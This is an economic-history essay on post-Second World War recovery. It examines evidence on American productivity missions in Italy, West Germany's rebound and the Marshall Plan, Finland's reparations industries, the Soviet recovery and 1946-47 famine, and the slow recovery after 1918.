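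Extra investment can't explain the whole rise in productivity, because Giorcelli's measure deducts the contribution of capital. The gain must have come from using people and equipment better or from buying better equipment, and the new managers may have helped with both. Some firms began exporting, which could have raised their revenue for reasons unrelated to how they ran the factory. Leaving out these new exporters reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

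Managers saw American plants, met others in their industry and then received three years of advice from American experts, and the study can't separate the effects of each. A trip without the follow-up might have achieved much less. The experts' visits could also have kept managers to their new habits because someone was coming back to check, although that can't explain why firms kept those habits for another twelve years.

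Management training helped most in larger firms that had been relatively unproductive, while machines helped already productive firms more. Less productive firms may have been unable to make full use of advanced equipment. Small firms found the new management methods harder to introduce, but those with fewer than 50 employees gained relatively more from them in the long run.

### Why the excluded firms did not catch up

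Giorcelli found almost no sign that the methods spread to firms outside the programme, even though maintaining machines and recording orders cost little and any firm could have copied these practices from a successful neighbour.

She suggests that other firms may not have known what the participants were doing, or may have attributed their success to other causes, such as new business contacts. This is believable for firms that had never applied, but less convincing for the excluded applicants, which knew that American methods existed and thought they were worth several weeks of a manager's time.

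A better explanation is that these firms didn't know how to put the methods into practice. Any written reports from the productivity teams that reached them had little visible effect. Much of what they lacked was probably tacit knowledge, such as how to persuade a foreman to give up an hour's production for maintenance. The participants had seen American managers at work and could get help from an adviser when they tried the methods themselves.

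The participants also had no reason to teach their competitors. Knowledge often spreads when employees change jobs, but hardly any of the trained managers did. In France, by contrast, the missions encouraged rival firms to open their plants to each other, so Italy's result may reflect the isolation of its small firms as much as the difficulty of the methods.

The excluded firms still grew at roughly the same rate as the Italian economy, where income per head rose by 6.5 percent a year between 1951 and 1955. They benefited from this boom without the training they had applied for, though less than they might have with it.

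The participants could have gained partly by taking customers from the excluded firms, which would exaggerate the benefit of the training. Giorcelli found that firms closer to participants in the same industry had slightly lower sales and productivity, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of these firms made goods they could sell anywhere in Italy. Since fewer than 800 firms were in the programme, any sales they took from other firms were probably spread thinly across the country.

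### The comparison with American firms

The 2019 study measures how far trained firms moved ahead of other Italian firms. In her 2023 paper, Giorcelli asked whether they also caught up with the American firms that had trained them. Her comparison covers 532 Italian firms that sent managers and 2,638 American firms that hosted them, from five years before the programme to ten years after.

She reports that the American firms were 52 percent more productive in 1951. This figure appears to be a mistake. The paper gives average productivity as 4.09 for the American firms and 2.69 for the Italian ones, and 4.09 is indeed 52 percent larger than 2.69. But the notes say that both numbers are logarithms, so the gap depends on the difference between them:

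e^(4.09 − 2.69) = e^1.40 ≈ 4.1

On this reading, the American firms were about four times as productive. The paper's other figures are consistent with this, as American firms sold about $85,000 worth of goods per worker and Italian firms about $20,000.

The paper is also inconsistent about how quickly the gap closed. According to its opening summary, Italian productivity grew on average 7.8 percent faster in the ten years after the programme began. According to its conclusion, the programme narrowed the gap by 7.8 percent *per year* between 1952 and 1958. A gain of 7.8 percent a year would more than double Italian productivity relative to American productivity in ten years, while a total gain of 7.8 percent would reduce a fourfold gap only to about 3.7 times.

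Giorcelli's equation supports the smaller figure. It has a single term for all the years after the programme, so it estimates how much higher Italian productivity was on average in those years than before, relative to the American firms, rather than an annual growth rate. But a gain of 7.8 percent doesn't fit her statement that by 1960 the spread of productivity among Italian firms looked fairly similar to that among American firms.

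As a further check in her draft, Giorcelli used the excluded Italian applicants to remove the effect of Italy's general recovery, and she says the result was virtually identical. If so, the training raised productivity by about 8 percent on average over ten years. This estimate fits poorly with her 2019 study, in which firms that only sent managers had already gained 15 percent in the first year, and the draft shows a larger gain for firms that also received machines. The way she calculated productivity does not explain the mismatch, because the older method gave the same 7.8 percent.

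Giorcelli calls the results correlations because nobody assigned the American hosts at random. Italian firms had been falling further behind their future hosts before the programme and began to catch up afterwards. That change is consistent with an effect of the training, but the paper does not give a reliable estimate of how much of the gap they closed. The 2019 comparison among Italian applicants is much better evidence.

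### Firms that already knew their trade

American instruction might not have helped every firm this much, because all the firms in the Italian comparison had chosen to apply, and many of the least productive firms had not. This may be one reason Britain's results were so much weaker. Broadberry and Crafts compared whole industries, including many firms with no interest in American methods, while Giorcelli compared only firms that wanted to learn them. The large Japanese companies that joined similar tours gained little in sales per worker, so small and medium-sized Italian firms may also have had more room to improve.

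Some evidence from outside Italy suggests that know-how can have lasting effects. In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li studied 156 industrial projects that the Soviet Union helped China build in the 1950s. Some plants received advanced machinery, and some also received training for their engineers and supervisors. The training had permanent effects. China was building an industry more than improving one, but like Italy it depended on a working economy abroad to supply the teachers.

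The programme was too small to have had much direct effect on the Italian economy. The 532 firms that applied for trips in the five provinces averaged 53 employees, or about 28,000 in total. Even a 50 percent gain at these firms would barely have raised national output.

The firms that applied in 1951 already had machines, customers and trained workers. The average eligible firm was 12 years old, and by one recent estimate, fighting and bombing had destroyed little more than a tenth of Italy's industrial capacity.

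Francesco Sartori, whose family firm made woollen cloth at Schio in Vicenza province, went to the United States in 1953. He noticed that Italians worked twice as long as Americans but finished half as much. He could learn a great deal from that comparison because he already ran a mill.

Giorcelli's figures therefore measure what outside know-how was worth to firms that were already operating, not what it would be worth to an economy trying to restart industries its people no longer knew how to run. Both groups in her study had their own skilled workers, so the value of those skills cancels out when she subtracts one group's growth from the other's. The excluded firms had only those skills, and about two-thirds were still in business fifteen years later.

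## West Germany: recovery from skills and plant that survived

The Italian firms that missed the American training carried on with the skills they already had. West Germany is a similar test for a whole economy. Its industry produced about a third of its prewar output in 1947 and roughly tripled production by 1951, while the country received less Marshall aid for its size than most other recipients.

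West Germany recovered largely because most of its factories and skilled workers had survived the war. But it also relied on imported food and cotton, and foreign governments decided what it could make and export.

### What was left in 1945

German industry came out of the war with more equipment than it had in the mid-1930s. By mid-1944, heavy wartime investment had raised the industrial capacity of the later West Germany to more than a third above its 1936 level, according to *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s* (Eichengreen and Ritschl, 2008). *Germany and the Political Economy of the Marshall Plan, 1947-1952* (Berger and Ritschl, 1995) cites earlier research estimating that bombing destroyed about 18 percent of the capital stock. Subtracting that loss leaves about 12 percent more capacity in 1945 than in 1936, close to the 13 percent that Eichengreen and Ritschl report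 for 1948.

These figures probably overstate the condition of the factories. They measure the gross capital stock, which counts a worn machine at full value until its owner scraps it, and some of the wartime equipment had little use in peacetime. Housing had also suffered much more than industry, which made it harder for workers to live near the factories. Even so, West Germany almost certainly had enough machinery to produce far more than it did in 1947.

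West Germany also had more people. Refugees and expellees from the lost eastern provinces and elsewhere in Eastern Europe made up 16 percent of its population by the end of 1946 and about 20 percent by 1952. Together with returning soldiers, they more than replaced the foreign forced labourers the war economy had relied on, who numbered about 3.8 million in the west in 1944. According to VoxEU, an economics website, skilled workers and thousands of small and medium-sized firms later left East Germany. West Germany took years to use all the skills it had gained, because many refugees first found work on farms and unemployment was still close to 10 percent at the start of the 1950s.

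Eichengreen and Ritschl's figures imply that output nevertheless fell by about 60 percent between 1944 and 1946, mostly in the last year of the war, while the capital stock fell by only about 17 percent. They attribute most of the lost output to a fall of about two-thirds in total factor productivity. Their measure of labour for these years matches the size of the whole population, so a refugee without a job lowers measured productivity just as a less efficient worker would. The fall in productivity therefore reflects idle people and machines as well as inefficient work.

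Output then doubled between 1946 and 1950. Workers could hardly have learned their trades from scratch in four years, so most of the necessary skills must have survived the collapse. The skills also had little time to fade, because although the occupation authorities closed most businesses in 1945, employment and the number of operating firms had reportedly returned to normal by about the turn of 1946.

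### Jánossy's thesis

Ferenc Jánossy, an economist at Hungary's planning board, built a general theory of postwar growth on this kind of recovery. In a 1966 book, published in English as *The End of the Economic Miracle*, he argued that population and education set the long-term path of an economy's output. War can push output far below that path by destroying machines and breaking up supply chains, but it leaves most of the workforce's training intact, so output can then grow unusually fast until it returns to the path.

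The recovery should continue well past the prewar level of output, because the path keeps rising during the lost years. Suppose an economy starts at 60 percent of its path, the path rises by 3 percent a year, and the economy takes ten years to return to it. Its yearly growth factor is then:

1.03 × (1 / 0.60)^(1/10) ≈ 1.084

The economy grows by about 8.4 percent a year for ten years and then slows to 3 percent. Actual West German output grew by nearly 8 percent a year in the 1950s and about 3.5 percent between 1960 and 1973. Berger and Ritschl credit Jánossy with predicting the slowdown. They also note his political purpose, which was to defend Hungary's reformist communism against the seemingly better growth records of Western Europe and the Soviet Union.

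Eichengreen and Ritschl tested the rival explanations for West Germany's growth. One is that the country was short of capital and caught up by investing. In the standard growth model, capital per worker should then have grown about three times as fast as output per worker. In the 1950s it grew more slowly, by 4.6 percent a year against 6.9 percent for output per worker. Another is that workers left unproductive farms for factories. Even on the extreme assumption that farms lost no output when these workers left, the move added at most 0.73 percentage points a year to growth.

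Economists have also compared countries to see whether those that lost more output in the war grew faster afterwards. The regressions have roughly this form:

growth = a + b × (starting income) + c × (wartime loss of output) + f × (share of workers in farming)

A positive c supports Jánossy. Rolf Dumke found such an effect in 1990. Peter Temin compared 15 Western European countries in 2002 and found a stronger role for farming and no statistically significant effect of the wartime loss. VoxEU nevertheless lists both studies as confirming the importance of reconstruction.

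When Eichengreen and Ritschl repeated Temin's test with the same data, they found that the wartime loss was significant for the 1950s after all. West Germany still grew about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than the equation predicted. They then measured the loss from 1941 to 1946 instead of 1938 to 1948, because the German economy had still been below its long-term path in 1938. That cut the unexplained growth to 0.6 points, and a more exact measure of growth rates cut it below 0.3. The choice of dates affects the result, and 15 countries are a small sample, but Eichengreen and Ritschl gave a sensible reason for the change. They also chose not to use 1944, which would have fitted even better, but forced labour and long hours had inflated output that year.

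Later work by the economic historian Tamás Vonyó supports the thesis over a longer period. In *Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth* (2008), he followed countries over time instead of comparing them once. He found that reconstruction explained most of the growth of the core Western industrial countries in the 1950s and 1960s, and most of the differences in growth between them. A growing labour force also helped a great deal.

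Vonyó (2014) found that West German industry produced more in 1955 than in 1938 only because it used more labour and capital, and that productivity took about ten years after the war to recover. This is compatible with the fast productivity growth that Eichengreen and Ritschl found after 1946, since much of that growth only made up for the collapse. Bocconi University, describing Vonyó's 2018 book on the subject, likewise attributes West Germany's modest postwar output to low productivity, not to a lack of plant or people.

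These tests support the pattern Jánossy predicted better than his explanation of it. The regressions measure lost output, not skills, so they would give the same result if surviving factories or institutions had brought the economy back to its path. German institutions largely survived. Eichengreen and Ritschl find that most of the managers who had organised the war economy still ran big business in the 1950s, and that West Germany kept the expanded vocational training system Germany had acquired in the 1930s. The regressions also cover only countries that could trade with the United States while they recovered, as do the estimates of Marshall aid's effect.

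### What had stopped production

From mid-1944 Allied bombers concentrated on electric power, synthetic fuel and the railways. Mines could no longer get their coal to power stations and factories, so many undamaged plants stopped. In the winter of 1946-47 the railways again limited how much industry could produce. Ships brought coal across the Atlantic to a region that normally exported it, but this covered only part of the shortage.

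The occupation also created obstacles. In September 1945 almost nothing was running in the western zones except a few sawmills working for the American army. Other firms reopened gradually, often after a long wait for a licence, and the four occupying powers had to negotiate deliveries between their zones. A joint British and American agency required foreigners trading with those two zones to use dollars and pay in advance, which deterred neighbours such as Belgium and the Netherlands. The Allies also capped German industrial output in 1946, but the caps can explain little of the overall shortfall because production was still far below them in 1947.

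Money was another obstacle. The Nazi government had printed far more of it than people could spend on the goods available, and had held prices down by law, a policy the occupiers kept. As in much of Europe in 1947, firms hoarded or bartered their goods, and workers had little reason to work extra hours.

Production began to recover too early for either Marshall aid or the currency reform to explain it. Industrial output normally fell towards the end of the year, but in late 1947 it didn't. The economic historian Werner Abelshauser regards this as the breakthrough and attributes it mainly to repairs to the transport system.

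### The currency reform of 1948

In June 1948 the Western Allies replaced the Reichsmark with a much smaller supply of Deutsche Marks. At about the same time Ludwig Erhard, who ran the economic administration of the merged British and American zones, freed the prices of most consumer goods. Clothing makers, for example, could now sell for money that would buy things. Officials kept controls on coal, electricity, rail fares and rents, so power stations still had to charge prewar prices.

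Official figures show industrial output jumping after the reform. Abelshauser suspected that much of the jump was an illusion, because firms had hidden some of their earlier production from the planners. He estimated their actual production from electricity data, since power stations could hardly hide their output. He assumed that each unit of electricity always produced the same amount of goods. His estimates of output before the reform were higher than the official figures, and the jump almost disappeared.

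Ritschl (1985) used the electricity figures to challenge this argument. If firms had merely begun to report honestly, power generation should not have changed, but it also jumped at the time of the reform. Berger and Ritschl add that planners allocated scarce materials according to reported output, so firms also had a reason to exaggerate.

The French zone received the new currency in 1948 but freed its prices more slowly than the other two zones, and its output did not jump. By mid-1949 it had freed prices to a similar extent and its output had caught up. This suggests that sound money did little until firms could also set their own prices. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the French zone differed in other ways; for example, it accepted almost no refugees. Berger and Ritschl also think the exact timing of its catch-up was probably chance.

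The reform therefore seems to have sped up a recovery that railway repairs had started. It could work quickly because the plant and workers were already there. The plans were partly German too. Erhard had begun studying postwar reform during the war, with money from the main industry association. But Germans could not issue a new currency under occupation, and the American army carried out the exchange.

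### The supplies from abroad

Most outside help in the first years came as relief rather than Marshall aid. American relief went mainly through an army programme called GARIOA (Government and Relief in Occupied Areas). The table uses Berger and Ritschl's figures, in millions of dollars.

| Year | American relief | Marshall aid | British aid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945-46 | 273 | – | 264 | 537 |
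| 1947 | 237 | – | 363 | 600 |
| 1948 | 788 | 142 | 90 | 1,020 |
| 1949 | 503 | 420 | 32 | 955 |
| 1950 | 178 | 303 | 1 | 481 |
| 1951 | 12 | 416 | – | 428 |

Foreign aid covered most of West Germany's imports from 1947 to 1949. Britain paid more than the United States until the end of 1947, even though it was short of dollars itself.

In *Hilfe und Selbsthilfe* ("Aid and Self-Help"), Abelshauser (1989) found from German and American files that Marshall aid started slowly. By August 1948 the British and American zones had received nothing except twine for binding the harvest. In one case the trade agency left purchase approvals in a drawer because the right green forms had not arrived. By the end of the year, just under $99 million in goods had arrived, about 27 percent of the amount promised. Only $22 million of that was for industry, and more than two-thirds of the industrial goods were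 cotton.

General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, wanted freight cars, mining equipment and raw materials. Aid officials also offered him fruit and vegetables from Italy and tobacco from Turkey, partly to help those countries sell their goods. Clay thought such imports might be good for Europe but gave Germany only "a temporary shot in the arm".

Abelshauser argues that West Germany generally had enough machines but lacked the raw materials to run them. For example, many Germans associated nylon stockings with American aid, but German firms were making their own by the autumn of 1948. Engineers from Saxony designed a knitting machine that a firm in Göppingen built, and a smaller model from Wiesbaden could knit three pairs in 25 minutes. Germans could design and build such machines soon after the collapse, but their mills still needed fibre.

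### Cotton and electricity

Knut Borchardt and Christoph Buchheim looked for places where a modest amount of Marshall aid had a large effect. In a 1987 article, they compared the output of German cotton mills with imports of raw cotton. According to Berger and Ritschl's summary, they found that the mills must have used up nearly all their stocks in the autumn of 1948. Borchardt and Buchheim argue that mill owners would hardly have taken this risk unless they expected American cotton soon. When the shipments were late that November, newspapers warned that textile production was about to break down.

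If so, the promise of aid raised output before the cotton arrived. The extra output came at a good time for Erhard's reform, because people with new money needed something to buy. Cotton made up more than two-thirds of the $22 million in industrial goods, or at least $15 million. At 30 cents to the mark, that was only a little over 0.1 percent of West Germany's national product in the second half of 1948.

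Abelshauser objects that a study of selected industries cannot show how much Marshall aid mattered to the economy as a whole. He had himself described the effect of announced deliveries in earlier work, and he later accepted that cotton had been a real bottleneck. But the mills also had cotton from other sources, and the shortage soon eased. In the spring of 1949 some importers were reluctant to take Marshall goods, which often cost more than the world price, and officials worried that Germany would leave part of its allocation unused.

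Borchardt and Buchheim's other case is electricity. A new state bank lent much of the money in West Germany's counterpart funds to power companies. Counterpart money supplied about a fifth of long-term capital formation in 1949, but it never reached 8 percent of a year's total fixed investment.

The electricity case is weaker evidence that Germany needed outside supplies. The power companies were short of money largely because the government held their prices below cost and controls on interest rates made their bonds unattractive. The counterpart funds were also in German marks, which could pay German workers but not buy foreign equipment. Abelshauser warns against counting both the marks and the original goods as foreign aid. In 1951 the government raised more money for coal, steel, power and transport through a levy on German industry, so the country could finance such investment from its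 own income once it had the political will.

### Germany's return to European trade

Berger and Ritschl think the debate about cotton and electricity misses the main purpose of the Marshall Plan. They argue that the plan would have been indispensable to West Germany even if it had transferred no resources. In their account, American officials wanted German factories to replace the United States as Western Europe's main supplier of machinery, which would save Germany's neighbours dollars and let Germany pay for imported food and raw materials.

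This plan required Germany's recent victims to let its industry grow again. France resisted. It had hoped to build up its own steel industry with coal from the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. In July 1947 George Kennan, who headed policy planning at the State Department, proposed giving the French a choice between higher German production and no American money for European recovery. American officials had similar leverage over coal, since France could get enough only from the Ruhr or the United States. They persuaded the other western occupiers to set Germany's required coal exports according to how much coal it mined.

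The arrangement survived an early test in 1950-51, when West Germany was importing much more than it could pay for. Its partners let it restrict imports temporarily instead of shutting it out of their trade. Creditors also agreed in London in 1953 to reduce its foreign debts. Eichengreen and Ritschl note that Germany could therefore build up foreign currency reserves while Britain was still servicing large debts, although the two countries saved at similar rates.

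Access to markets probably mattered more to West Germany than Marshall goods did, but it is hard to test whether the plan was indispensable. Belgium and the Netherlands already wanted to trade with Germany, and Britain had reason to let the Ruhr recover because it was paying to support the people there. Some of the American contribution was also the removal of restrictions that the occupiers had imposed.

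### Which supplies were critical

Food was the most critical supply until 1948. Official rations in the cities often barely kept people alive, and the western zones had to feed millions of refugees. Freer prices brought hidden grain to market after the 1948 currency reform, but they could not have made up for a poor harvest in the spring of 1947. Relief shipments kept people fit enough to mine coal and repair railways before the Marshall Plan began.

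Coal was different because Germany had plenty in the ground. American coal was useful in 1946-47, but German miners and railwaymen could end the shortage themselves as long as they had enough to eat. Machinery was even less urgent, since so much had survived and German engineers could make more.

Cotton cost very little but was critical for a few months in 1948. German mills could have paid for it themselves if they had had a working export trade, but they still needed someone abroad to grow and sell it. Synthetic fibres might have replaced some of it, though probably not fast enough to keep the mills running that winter.

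## Recovery on other terms: Finland, the Soviet Union and Europe after 1918

West Germany recovered with foreign food and cotton, but it was in the Marshall Plan, so its case can't show what would have happened outside the plan. Finland and the Soviet Union stayed out and still regained their prewar income per head about as early as most of the countries that joined. After 1918, Europe had access to an undamaged American economy and willing lenders, yet it recovered slowly.

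In *The Soviet Union after 1945*, Harrison (2010) used the economist Angus Maddison's estimates to find the first year each country's income per head exceeded its 1938 level.

| Year | In the Marshall Plan | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Denmark, Norway | Finland |
| 1948 | Belgium, Netherlands | Soviet Union |
| 1949 | France | |
| 1950 | Austria, Italy | |
| 1954 | Germany (only the West received aid) | |
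| 1956 | Greece | |

Denmark, Norway and Finland had all recovered by this measure before the first Marshall shipment, which shows that a European country could return to its prewar income without Marshall aid. The countries that took longest had mostly suffered more damage, so the table is weak evidence of how well the aid worked.

### Finland

Finland fought the Soviet Union twice during the war and signed an armistice in September 1944. It gave up Karelia, which had produced about a tenth of its industrial output and a quarter of its pulp, and had to resettle 422,000 people from the lost territories. But according to Pihkala's *The Political Economy of Post-War Finland, 1945-1952* (1999), the war destroyed only about 2% of the country's wealth. Like West Germany, Finland therefore still had most of its factories and the people who ran them.

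The armistice also required Finland to send the Soviet Union $300 million worth of goods over six years, at prices close to those of 1938. This was one and a half times Finland's exports in 1938. The Soviet Union later gave Finland two more years to deliver the goods and halved the remaining debt in 1948, which reduced the total to $226.5 million. At the prices of the time, the goods were worth roughly twice as much.

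Pihkala agrees that Finland's total output passed its prewar level by 1946, but he dates the recovery of output per head to 1948, two years later than Harrison does. He connects the delay to reparations, which may explain the difference. Ships built for the Soviet Union added to Finnish output but not to what Finns could consume, and household incomes also didn't pass their prewar level until 1948.

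Finland needed aid as much as its neighbours did, but it did not attend the Marshall Plan conference that opened in Paris on 12 July 1947. Four days earlier, the Soviet-led Allied Control Commission had called in the Finnish prime minister and reminded him that the peace treaty still awaited ratification and that the reparations terms could become harsher.

Marshall aid gave the average recipient 2 to 2.5 percent of its national income a year, while Finland paid out, on average, a larger share of its own in reparations. Pihkala puts the cost at 4.5 percent of GDP a year in 1945-47, falling to 1.5 percent by 1950-52. His figures average about 3 percent over the eight years, while *War Reparations, Structural Change, and Intergenerational Mobility* (Mitrunen 2024) gives 4 percent.

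But Finland had plenty of other outside help. When it asked the United States for loans in December 1944, American officials refused to lend money that might pay for reparations to the Soviet Union. They changed their minds within a year, and the US Export-Import Bank lent about $40 million by the end of 1945 and another $30 million in January 1947, for cotton, grain, coal, steel, trucks and machinery. Sweden also lent money, and Argentina, Brazil and Colombia gave credit for raw materials and coffee.

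Finland borrowed $126 million in long-term loans from abroad between 1945 and 1948. This was less than half of what Denmark received in Marshall aid, and Finland had to pay it back. Still, Mitrunen calculates that it would have covered about 60 percent of the reparations bill in the early years. Finland also received foreign gifts in 1946 worth 15 percent of that year's reparations deliveries.

Finland could also sell timber to Britain, which badly needed it and from August 1945 paid with raw materials and some dollars. Timber prices rose after the war, so each shipment bought more imports. Pihkala concludes that Finland gained indirectly from Western Europe's recovery, so it probably benefited from Marshall aid through its customers. Finland's experience shows that a lightly damaged country could recover without American grants, but not that it could have recovered without foreign credit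 and trade.

### The industries Finland had to build up

The Soviet Union had its own timber and wanted machines. About two-thirds of the goods it demanded were ships, locomotives, engines, cables and other products of the metal industry, which had supplied only about 2 percent of Finland's prewar exports. Finnish firms reported that they could make at most 200 kilometres of power cable a year, and the Soviet Union ordered 375. Finland had built 14 large ships between 1924 and 1938, and it built 581 during the reparations years.

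A state agency, Soteva, organised the work. It chose which firm would make each product, usually the one with the closest experience, and paid up to half the price in advance. Firms mostly enlarged their existing factories. A machine-gun factory switched to making sewing machines, and cannon factories made parts for locomotives and papermaking machinery. According to the agency's vice president, Ilmari Harki, the worst early shortages were of foreign capital, materials and skilled labour. Companies and the state set up training programmes and vocational schools, and Soteva helped firms obtain licences to make foreign designs.

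Mitrunen followed 162 Finnish industries from 1934 to 1970 and measured each one's exposure to the reparations as the value of its deliveries divided by its 1943 workforce. He compared more and less exposed industries before and after 1944, much as Giorcelli compared Italian firms inside and outside the American programme. The more and less exposed Finnish industries had been growing at similar rates before the reparations began.

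After 1944, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised an industry's production by about 20 percent and its number of workers by 17 percent. These effects kept growing after the last delivery in 1952, reaching about 35 percent for production and 22 percent for workers by 1970. Advanced industries such as shipbuilding and machinery accounted for most of the effects.

Finland's heavy industry might have grown without the reparations, because all of Europe was rebuilding. Mitrunen checked this against the same industries in Norway, which paid no reparations. They grew only slightly faster than other Norwegian industries, and the difference could have been due to chance. The reparations programme therefore probably caused most of the extra growth in Finland.

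The evidence that the programme made these industries larger is stronger than the evidence that it made them more efficient. Averaged over the years after 1944, value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials) rose by about 15 percent, slightly less than employment did. The study also can't show that Finland as a whole gained from paying reparations, because comparing industries leaves out burdens they all shared, such as higher taxes and fewer imports for consumers.

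The industries may have kept growing because they had new skills and machines, or because the Soviet Union went on buying from them. Pihkala notes that Finnish shipyards and metal firms came to depend on Soviet orders, and a five-year trade agreement in 1950 secured some of them. Mitrunen puts more weight on the investment and training, but his results also fit the explanation based on Soviet demand.

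Finland, with 60 percent of its workers in farming and forestry, learned within eight years to make large quantities of goods it had hardly made before. This was harder than restarting old industries, and Finland did it without anything like the American productivity missions. But it already had engineers and working factories when it started, and it could buy foreign machines and designs.

### The Soviet Union

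The Soviet Union suffered far more than Finland. Harrison puts its losses at 25 million premature deaths, about one citizen in eight, and a third of its national wealth. Yet its income per head was back at the 1938 level by 1948. The same recovery had taken seven to ten years of peace after the First World War and the civil war that followed.

The date is less certain than it looks, because Harrison had no figure for 1945 and assumed that income that year was the same as in 1946. Income per head also includes tanks and atomic research, and the government spent a larger share of output on the military than before the war. So income per head probably overstates how well off Soviet citizens were in 1948.

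Harrison explains the Soviet recovery mainly by how far the economy had fallen behind. He applies Ferenc Jánossy's theory, which economists have also used for West Germany, and attributes the shortfall to earlier shocks as well as the war. The economy had not fully recovered from the revolution and civil war when Stalin forced peasants into collective farms. The purges of 1937 then killed many managers and engineers, and the German invasion followed. Output per worker grew by 3.8 percent a year from 1946 to 1961, which on this view was mostly catching up, but by only 1.3 percent a year over the whole period from 1913 to 1973.

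Part of the postwar drop in productivity came from the change to peacetime production. By Harrison's figures, this change did more harm than the change to war production in 1941. Tank factories needed new plans, tools and supplies before they could make tractors, but they did not need rebuilding. This kind of loss can disappear quickly once managers have reorganised the work.

Harrison also asks why the Soviet system managed to use this opportunity, since its institutions were if anything more rigid than before the war. He suggests that people's conduct under German occupation had shown Stalin who his opponents were, so he could punish selectively instead of terrorising everyone. This might have spared some of the skilled people the economy needed, but the explanation is hard to test.

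### What the Soviet Union took from abroad

Harrison's explanation leaves out the goods and people that the Soviet Union obtained from other countries. The largest supply came from the United States, which sent about $11 billion worth of goods under Lend-Lease, its wartime programme of aid to allies. That was not far short of the whole Marshall Plan. Soldiers used up most of the weapons and much of the food, but many of the trucks, locomotives and machine tools were still working after 1945. When the programme ended, the Soviet government bought some of the remaining industrial equipment on credit.

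The Soviet Union also dismantled factories and railway lines in its zone of Germany and shipped them home. Some of the machinery rusted in railway yards before anyone could reassemble it. East German factories that stayed open had to hand over part of their production. In October 1946 Soviet officials moved more than 2,000 German specialists, with their families, to the Soviet Union to work on rockets, aircraft and other advanced technology. Western Europe was learning from American experts at about the same time, but most of the Germans sent to the Soviet Union had no choice about going.

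In one well-documented example, Finland's reparations included machinery worth about $70 million at 1938 prices, new ships worth $66 million and cables worth $13 million. Hungary's and Romania's reparations were also set at $300 million each. These sums were small relative to the Soviet economy, but it was short of the goods. The head of the Soviet reparations delegation in Finland said that his country desperately needed to import cable.

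It is hard to say how much all this sped up the recovery. A dismantled factory was worth much less in a Soviet railway yard than it had been in Saxony, and adding up dollar values would not show that loss. The Soviet Union had refused Marshall aid, but its recovery cannot count as unaided, because it used American, German and Finnish equipment and some German know-how.

### The famine of 1946-47

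A drought in 1946 cut the Soviet grain harvest from 47.3 to 39.6 million tons. *The 1947 Soviet famine and the entitlement approach to famines* (Ellman, 2000) used newly opened archives to estimate that 1 to 1.5 million people died as a result. Most of the shortfall hit the countryside. The state took 17.5 million tons, a slightly larger share of the harvest than the year before, which left farms and villages with 19 percent less grain for food, animals and seed.

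The government's grain reserves stood at 6 million tons in July 1946 and still stood at 4.7 million a year later, although not all of that was wheat and rye. Feeding 1.5 million people for a year at roughly 200 kilograms each would have taken 0.3 million tons. Relief would have taken more, since nobody could know in advance which hungry people would die. Even so, Ellman concludes that the state's surplus stocks were probably large enough to have fed everyone who starved.

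Officials did respond to the famine. They lent farms more seed and cut exports from 1.2 million tons in the farming year before the drought to 0.4 million in the year after it. In December 1946 they ordered a million tons of grain and soya beans from a Chinese firm, but because of poor transport only 181,700 tons had arrived by late March. They could have released more of their own grain much sooner. In July 1947 a decree in Ukraine even listed famine relief among the reasons for building up reserves.

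Foreign grain could have saved lives, as American relief did in Germany. But a lack of it was not the main cause of the famine, and more imports might have gone into the reserves. Average income was recovering while the government let people starve, so national recovery figures are weak evidence of whether everyone survived the worst year.

### Europe after 1918

The years after the First World War are a test of whether outside help is enough for recovery. The United States was undamaged, and its investors were eager to lend. Nearly every European country could soon borrow abroad again, including Germany until 1921. The table gives De Long and Eichengreen's figures for Europe's payments after each war, in billions of dollars a year at 1946-47 prices.

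| | 1919-20 | 1946-47 |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| Overall external deficit | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| Covered by running down assets | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Covered by American loans and grants | 2.8 | 4.9 |

Europe imported slightly more after the First World War than after the Second, with less American money, because its shipping and foreign investments still earned a good income. It also had less to repair, since most of the destruction lay in a narrow belt along the trenches. Output per head in Britain, France and Germany had fallen by about a sixth, compared with at least a quarter after 1945.

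Yet these three countries needed sixteen years after the First World War to recover as far as they did in six years after the Second, when their income per head was more than 10 percent above its prewar level. Western European steel production passed its prewar level nine years after the first war and five years after the second.

Comparing sixteen years with six somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the Great Depression began eleven years after the first war and delayed the recovery further. But Europe had still not reached that level when the Depression began. Steel is a fairer comparison, and it still took nearly twice as long to recover after the first war as after the second.

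De Long and Eichengreen blame the slow recovery on conflict over who would pay for the war. Governments argued over reparations and war debts. Within each country, taxpayers, workers and holders of government bonds all tried to pass the cost to someone else. These disputes were wars of attrition, like the ones behind the inflation of the 1940s, and production suffered while they lasted.

Western European coal output, for example, fell from 83 percent of its prewar level in 1920 to 72 percent in 1921. Central banks accepted falling prices and lower production to restore their currencies' old value in gold, which protected people with savings. They also let an American recession spread to Europe. Coal output fell again in 1923, when negotiations over German reparations broke down and France occupied the Ruhr. It fell a third time in 1926, when British miners stopped work over wage cuts that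 followed Britain's return to gold.

Europe had the coal and the miners in each of these years, and it could buy what it needed from America. More skill or imported machinery would not have ended the disputes. The American recession also shows that a large outside economy can hold back others when its demand falls.

De Long and Eichengreen argue that after 1945 people remembered how badly these struggles had ended and were more willing to compromise. No central bank tried as hard to push prices back down, and Marshall aid rewarded governments that stabilised their economies. The economist Mancur Olson suggested instead that the second war had broken up the groups that would have fought over the costs. De Long and Eichengreen reply that such groups still existed but behaved differently, which is consistent with the strength of unions and Communist parties at the time.

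A different objection is that Europe may have recovered faster after 1945 partly because it had fallen further, as Jánossy's theory predicts. De Long and Eichengreen thought this effect disappeared once they accounted for investment and trade, but Eichengreen and Ritschl later found evidence for it. Such a rebound could explain some of the difference in speed, but not why coal output fell three times in six years.

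Europe in the 1920s also relied on private loans rather than grants planned over several years. It had to repay the loans, and lenders could stop lending when they lost confidence. The 1920s therefore show that an intact American economy and ready credit were not enough by themselves, but grants on the scale of the Marshall Plan might still have worked.

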